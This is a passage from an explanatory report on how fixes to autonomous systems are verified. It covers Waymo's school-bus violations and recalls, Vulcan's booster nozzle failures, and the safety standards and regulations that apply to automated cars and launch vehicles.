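| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate |

The update prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. The same release included other improvements to how the cars behave around school buses, which was sensible for safety but makes the effect of any single change harder to measure.

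The Austin school district (Austin ISD) disputed that the repair was working. In a letter of 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, the district's lawyers counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

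Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. They show that the assurance came too early, but they are weak evidence against the repair itself, because Waymo only began installing it that day and finished on 17 November.

### The same violation with a different cause

A half-finished installation can't explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. In early December, the district also lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. "After that, they had another two or three violations," the district's transport director told School Transportation News in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School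 Buses*.

The violation of 12 January is the best documented. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account:

1. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop for it.
2. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
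3. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. In the defect behind Waymo's recall, the software moved the car on its own because the car seemed to be in the way, but in January the car waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. The November repair could therefore have worked as intended without preventing this violation. Testing only the driving software would also have missed the problem if the testers always answered the car's questions correctly.

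The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and one incident can't explain the others. But some evidence suggests that the violations had several causes from the start. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. Waymo also attributes only 12 citations to the defect, while Austin alone had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some of the additional violations may not have led to citations or may have happened after Waymo's count ended.

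Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures are only weak evidence of this. The district counted 19 violations in roughly 13 weeks up to 20 November and five more in the eight weeks to mid-January. If holidays took up three of those eight weeks, the rate fell from 1.5 violations per school week to one. Even if the repair had done nothing, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about three times in ten.

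### What the federal inquiry has established

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry, which covers 2,895 vehicles, is a recall query, meaning it examines whether a recall fixed the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the regulator's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date."

Cars kept passing school buses after the repair. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair was inadequate, and it is still investigating what caused the later incidents. The repair could have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 10 violations in the 10 weeks before a repair and 12 in the 24 weeks after it, the weekly rate would have halved.

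Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo's fleet because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing. They also don't know how many stopped school buses the cars have encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle, and for details of Waymo's software changes and tests, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

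*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Waymo responded to the new inquiry by saying it had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, later changes may have solved the problem. But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and other districts may record much less. The first violation that Waymo traced to the defect did not lead to a citation.

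### How many school buses would be enough?

Suppose the requirement is fewer than one violation in 100,000 encounters with stopped school buses. By the zero-failure rule described earlier, showing this with 95% confidence takes:

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000 encounters without a violation

A single violation during the test would raise the number to about 470,000.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Blad. Reaching 300,000 encounters would take 100 school weeks, or nearly three school years, at 3,000 a week, and 33 weeks at 9,000 a week. Waymo would probably release new software several times in either period, and each release would make it harder to justify counting earlier encounters.

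Waymo's early record fell well short of this standard. Even if its cars met 10,000 stopped buses a week and broke the law only in Austin, one violation a week would be a rate of one in 10,000, ten times the limit.

The period since March looks better. Assume 24 school weeks between then and early November, with 3,000 encounters a week. If none of those 72,000 encounters led to a violation, the true rate is probably below one in 24,000. If only half of violations lead to a citation, the absence of citations supports a limit of just one in 12,000. This would be an improvement, but it is still far from one in 100,000.

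Peña also said he was confident that Waymo's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That claim sets a less demanding standard, and it may be true. Austin's police had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles passing school buses, and Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of them. But nobody can compare the rates without knowing how often each group encountered school buses. The police instead compared how often violations were repeated. About 98% of the people cited in the first semester were not cited again. This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because it owns many cars and most people own one or two. But Waymo can change the behaviour of every car with one update, so it should find it easier to avoid repeating a mistake.

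### Keeping the cars away from the problem

Before a software repair is ready, a company can reduce the danger by narrowing the operational design domain, meaning the conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, the day one of its cars drove into the flooded lane in San Antonio. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood.

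Suppose a fleet meets 100 such floods a year and drives into 20 of them. Restrictions that avoid 95 of the floods would cut the expected number of entries to one, without any change in how the cars respond to water. But a restriction works only where somebody predicts the flood. Also, with only five floods a year, the fleet would need 20 times as long to show on the road that a later software repair worked, so engineers would have to rely more on simulation and closed tracks. Waymo was still developing its final repair when it filed the recall in May.

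A failure can recur when a company repairs only one of its causes and then lifts a restriction, as happened with Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or done both.

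Waymo restricted freeway driving again, this time until it had identified and addressed the root causes. It began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo filed its report on 2 July, too soon for the renewed driving to show much about whether the repair worked.

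| Problem | Restriction while the repair was under way | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses | No pause during school-bus hours | 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded fast roads | Weather and map limits from 20 April 2026 | In development in May 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | Freeway limits in April and again from 19 May 2026 | 16 to 29 June 2026 |

Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, a pause of about eight hours each school day. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson said in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The company believed its recent fixes were enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

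Once violations continued after 17 November, a temporary pause would have protected students while Waymo looked for the remaining causes. Waymo's decision not to pause can be defended on the grounds that human drivers on the same trips would also have passed some school buses, and that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes overall. But that defense depends on how the cars behave around school buses in particular, which was in doubt.

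### Vulcan's nozzles

Rocket engineers have far fewer chances to check a repair. United Launch Alliance's Vulcan rocket lost a nozzle from a solid booster about 30 seconds after liftoff on its second flight, in October 2024, and again on its fourth, in February 2026, but delivered its payloads both times. After the February flight, the US Space Force paused its national-security launches on Vulcan, and the company changed the nozzle's design and manufacturing process. On the fifth flight, on 15 November 2026, the boosters appeared to work normally.

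One clean flight is a good sign but weak evidence. Vulcan had lost a nozzle on two of its first four flights. If the chance of losing one were still 50% per flight, it would take five clean flights in a row to bring the probability of such a run below 5%. The third flight had also kept its nozzles, but the fourth lost one. For now, confidence in the new nozzle has to depend mostly on whether engineers understood why the old one failed and tested the new one under realistic heat and pressure. Space One's repairs to Kairos haven't flown yet.

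Vulcan's fifth flight failed for a different reason. The first stage underperformed from just after liftoff, so the upper stage separated too low and too slow to reach orbit, and 40 Amazon internet satellites were lost. According to Wall (2026), in *ULA traces Vulcan Centaur rocket failure to 'inadequate fuel supply'*, the company has traced the failure to an inadequate supply of propellant to the first-stage engines, but it was still investigating the root cause on 18 November. Because Vulcan delivered its payloads on both flights when a nozzle fell off and lost them on a flight when the new nozzles appear to have held, engineers have to judge the repair by measuring the nozzle itself, not by whether the mission succeeded.

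## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

Waymo decided for itself when its repaired cars could return to freeways, because US law doesn't require a federal regulator to approve the software first. In the European Union, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell an automated car. A US rocket company needs a launch licence, but the licence has little to do with whether the rocket will reach orbit.

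Nobody can test these systems for long enough to measure how often their rarest failures occur, so test results alone can't satisfy a standard or a regulator. Engineers also submit calculations, records of how they developed the system, and an argument that the evidence supports their safety claims.

### Four standards for the road

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the car is in a situation where it matters (1 to 4), and for how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (1 to 3). ISO prints the result as a table, but adding the three ratings gives the same safety integrity level:

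- 10: level D, the strictest
- 9: level C
- 8: level B
- 7: level A
- 6 or less: ordinary quality control

Suppose an unwanted steering torque could kill somebody (severity 3) on roads the car uses all the time (exposure 4), but almost any driver could hold the wheel against it (controllability 1). The ratings add up to 8, which is level B. In a driverless car nobody is holding the wheel, so controllability becomes 3 and the same hazard moves to level D. Engineers then have to show by calculation that random hardware faults will cause it less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard prescribes methods instead of a failure rate, including the code review and coverage testing that Borg and colleagues found unsuitable for deep neural networks.

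ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, as in the Uber crash in Tempe, where the car's software worked as programmed. Engineers list conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger a dangerous response, and test how the car responds to them. They also have to search for unlisted dangerous situations and argue that few remain. Machine learning makes that search harder because a network can depend on details that engineers wouldn't think to list, like the orange shirts in Koopman's example.

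ISO/PAS 8800 extends both standards to artificial intelligence in vehicles. Under it, engineers specify and verify data much as they would a component. They write down which conditions the data must cover and how accurate the labels must be, then check the data against both requirements. They also test the trained network and watch for changes in conditions after release. The document doesn't set a maximum failure rate for a pedestrian detector, so the developer has to choose one and justify it.

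UL 4600 applies to the whole autonomous vehicle and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the safety case has to address, and it requires an assessor independent of the design team. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so two companies could conform with cars that are not equally safe. US federal law doesn't require any of these four standards.

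### A claim and what would defeat it

A full safety case can contain hundreds of claims. The table sketches one, using invented test results and the tightest bend that Kaihara and colleagues studied.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the main steering controller fails, the car stays in its lane |
| Argument | The spare controller takes over before the car has drifted too far |
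| Evidence | The car has 240 ms to restore steering, and the slowest of 3,000 switchovers took 40 ms |
| Assumption | No single fault disables both controllers |
| Counterargument | Both controllers draw power from one converter, and a dip in its voltage restarts both |

The counterargument defeats the claim even though all 3,000 test results are correct. The testers made the main controller fail by cutting its signal, which left the converter working, so another 3,000 tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The company could fit a second converter, or limit the claim to faults inside one controller and find a separate response to a loss of power.

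Somebody first has to think of questioning the converter, and an outsider may be more likely to do so than the engineers who chose it. The same is true of assumptions about people. For example, a claim that Waymo's cars wait for stopped school buses depends on remote assistants recognising the bus, which one assistant failed to do in January 2026.

### How aviation checks software

DO-178C, the main standard for airliner software, has five levels, from E, where a failure wouldn't affect safety, to A, where it could be catastrophic. At level A, developers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and the code back to the requirements. They must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose software shuts down an engine if a pump is slow and a second sensor confirms it. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition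 true alone. If ten conditions all had to be true, developers would need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 that cover every combination.

Neither method shows much about a neural network, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed an approach called learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the data represent those conditions. They estimate how much worse the network will perform on new inputs than on its training data, then check the network again after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. The last check matters because a proof about a network's formula may not hold for the program that runs it, as Manino and colleagues showed.

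In November 2025, EASA turned its earlier guidance into a formal proposal. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works under their oversight, and leaves fully autonomous systems for later. It therefore doesn't cover a network that has to respond within half a second without human supervision.

### Launch licences protect the public

NASA sets its own requirements for rockets that carry its crews. Its guidance on certifying autonomous flight termination software for crewed launches refers to two rulebooks, one for software and one for human rating (certifying a vehicle to carry people). For safety-critical components, the software rules require the same condition-by-condition testing as DO-178C's level A. On NASA's most important projects, a team from outside the project also verifies the software. The human-rating rules require tolerance of a software error. They also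 require that a destruct command automatically start the crew's escape and that the rocket delay its destruction long enough for the capsule to get clear.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches. Its *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Software and Computing System Safety* (2006) explains that the agency regulates launches only as far as public health, public safety and the safety of property require. Under the FAA's current rules, known as Part 450, a launch may cause no more than 0.0001 public casualties on average, or one casualty per 10,000 launches.

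A launch licence therefore concerns danger to the public and doesn't certify that the mission will succeed or that passengers will be safe. Vulcan's fifth flight lost 40 satellites, but that loss alone doesn't mean the public was in danger. In principle, a rocket that failed on every flight could qualify if its debris always fell in empty sea. Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating passenger safety until 2028.

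The FAA applies the same public-safety test to software. Under FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a company has to identify every computing item that affects public safety and set stricter requirements for the more critical ones. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) describes two grades of flight safety system, the equipment that ends a dangerous flight. The grade depends on how many casualties a failure would cause on average if it happened:

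- more than 0.01: a highly reliable system
- between 0.001 and 0.01: a system that meets less demanding requirements

Suppose that if an engine failed, the falling stage would have a 2% chance of seriously injuring one person. That is an average of 0.02 serious injuries per failure, so the rocket needs the highly reliable system. The calculation leaves out the probability of the engine failure, so a company can't avoid the stricter requirements by arguing that its engines seldom fail. Even at the lower grade, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety-critical system design, test, and documentation* requires a design in which no credible fault can increase the risk to the public.

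The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence for a flight termination system, and Part 450 keeps that figure for highly reliable systems. Demonstrating that reliability would take 2,995 successful terminations under the zero-failure rule. The regulation instead accepts a statistically valid model, so engineers can combine the failure rates of batteries, receivers and detonators. The accuracy of their result depends on how well they account for common-cause failures.

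The older launch rules, Part 417 of the Code of Federal Regulations, also require the same 0.999 reliability for the ground equipment that sends a termination command. If the ground and onboard halves each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole chain has about a one in 500 chance of failing. The chance of sending an unwanted command must be far lower, at less than one in ten million per flight. No single failure may block a command or cause a false one.

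Part 417 also requires a company to repeat all the acceptance tests if it replaces hardware or software in the command system with a version that isn't identical, much as Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every fix. The regulation also requires safety staff to have two independent sources for the rocket's position, at least one of them independent of its guidance system. Ariane 5's twin navigation units alone would not have met that requirement.

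### Certifying an autonomous termination system

In an autonomous system, the onboard software that decides to end the flight needs certifying as well. The US Space Force runs the main government launch ranges in the United States. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* lists a certification roadmap for autonomous systems, along with guides and test templates for parts of the work. In outline, a company and the range go through these steps:

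1. They agree which requirements apply. The main standards are RCC 319 for termination systems and RCC 324 for tracking.
2. Engineers analyse the design to show that no single fault can prevent a necessary termination. This normally requires two separate channels, each with its own power and computer.
3. They test sample hardware beyond the vibration, shock and temperatures expected in flight, and then test each unit that will fly.
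4. A team independent of the developers verifies the flight software.
5. The company and the range validate the mission data load, a file that contains the safety rules and limits for a particular flight.
6. They test the installed system before launch.

The mission data load needs particular care because it can change from flight to flight while the software stays the same. Testers simulate healthy and failing flights and check that the software ends only the dangerous ones. Vandenberg publishes a template of test cases and a timeline for this work.

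Such a campaign could still miss a wrong prediction like the one that ended the first Kairos flight, if the simulated flights and the limits both rely on it. An independent team can catch the error only if it also checks where the prediction came from.

Under Part 417, the FAA accepts a safety system that a federal range has approved, without further proof, if the FAA has assessed the range and the company has contracted with the range for the service.

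### The law for automated cars in late 2026

Countries differ most in what happens before an automated car reaches the road.

| Regime | Before deployment | Afterwards | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle, and some states require permits | NHTSA investigates and can order recalls; states can suspend permits | No federal standard for how an automated car drives |
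| European Union | A national authority approves the vehicle type | Authorities can order recalls or withdraw approval | A cap of 1,500 registrations per type a year, with automated parking the first exception |
| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle | The government can suspend or withdraw authorisation | Full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
| China | The industry ministry approves models, and cities license trials | The market regulator oversees recalls | National standard drafted by June 2026 |
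| UN Regulation 185 | An authority in a participating country approves the vehicle type | The manufacturer monitors its vehicles and reports to authorities | Not yet in force |

US manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. In June 2026 the Department of Transportation proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* reported that the administration was also developing rules on how automated cars behave.

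Congress has considered requiring safety cases. A draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case that describes the car's hardware, software, sensors and operating conditions, and how the car avoids crashes and handles pedestrians, according to FenderBender's *House Hearing Debates Autonomous Vehicles and Data Access Issues* (2026). FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reported that the bill as introduced would also stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems. The bill advanced in the House by 12 votes to 11, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*.

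A separate proposal for trucks had much wider support. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes a 62–2 committee vote on a bill that would require manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The full House had not passed the bill, despite the headline.

The EU has gone furthest with fixed tests, but for an easy case, cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets requirements for these cars so that manufacturers can eventually sell them in unlimited numbers. The cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. Testers place an object behind a bend, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the parking space, and move one across the car's path. The car must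 go straight to a minimal risk condition if it recognises that it is damaged, but it may carry on if a brief positioning error only makes it seem to have left its permitted area.

An absolute ban on such collisions is conceivable at parking speeds, because a car braking at 8 m/s² stops from 30 km/h in about 4.3 metres. The regulation still leaves room for judgement, because the approval authority sets the pass mark and the manufacturer specifies the smallest road user that its system can detect. That size matters because a test with a standing child would reveal little about whether the system can detect a crawling one.

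Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a stricter comparison than the one in Waymo's crash statistics. The Act also makes a named company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives.

China is writing a mandatory standard for Level 3 cars, which may still ask a person to take over, and Level 4 cars, which need no such person within their design limits. Two state-media accounts published on 26 June 2026 differ on its progress. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the ministry was accelerating the work, while 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, wrote that drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval.

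### One UN text under two agreements

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that governments voted for the same rules under two agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with approval in one participating country can sell the vehicle in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not require countries to recognize each other's approvals.

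Each country in the 1998 agreement decides how to use the rules. A government that can't adopt them must give its reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations.

The version for the 1958 agreement is not yet law. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. Objections from 13 of the 62 parties would block it. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) instead predicted that it would take effect in about a month.

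Sidley's account of the draft describes what manufacturers will have to provide:

- a safety management system, with regular internal and external audits
- a safety case showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
- continued monitoring and reports to the authorities
- a recorder for safety-related driving data

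The draft also required an automated car to reduce the severity of a collision it can't avoid. Uber's test car in Tempe would have broken that rule, because it was designed not to brake hard once a crash was inevitable. But Sidley notes that the draft contained no numerical performance requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who helped lead the work said the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring.

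Under the 1958 agreement, if one country's authority accepts a weak argument about a shared power converter, the car can go on sale in dozens of other countries.

### Who should judge the evidence?

Koopman argues that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own safety cases. A company that has spent billions on a car and promised a launch date has strong reasons to accept a doubtful argument. An independent assessor must be able to see the evidence and reject the case, but doesn't have to be a government official.

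Developers who defend self-certification reply that driving systems differ too much for one set of tests, and that companies would design for the test. AAMVA (2026), which represents US motor vehicle administrators, shares part of this view and supported the UN draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Not all manufacturers oppose federal rules. Fox News reported that Tesla and Honda praised the SELF DRIVE Act, and that Honda wanted a single national standard.

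Developers can also cite crash data. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is better evidence about ordinary driving than any assessor's opinion of its documents. But such data are available only after deployment and show very little about responses to rare faults. Independent assessment would be most useful for those responses, because the evidence for them consists mainly of arguments and assumptions that an assessor can check before a fault occurs.

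Approval in advance can also fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had certified the design. A flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, so the approval was not independent enough. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* treats the new UN rules as a beginning, not as definitive validation of the technology.

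Waiting for approval can also delay a repair. Waymo installed its school-bus update on every affected car within three weeks of deciding on it. If an authority had needed two months to review the change first, the cars would have driven near school buses with the old software for that much longer, unless the authority had also ordered them to stay away.
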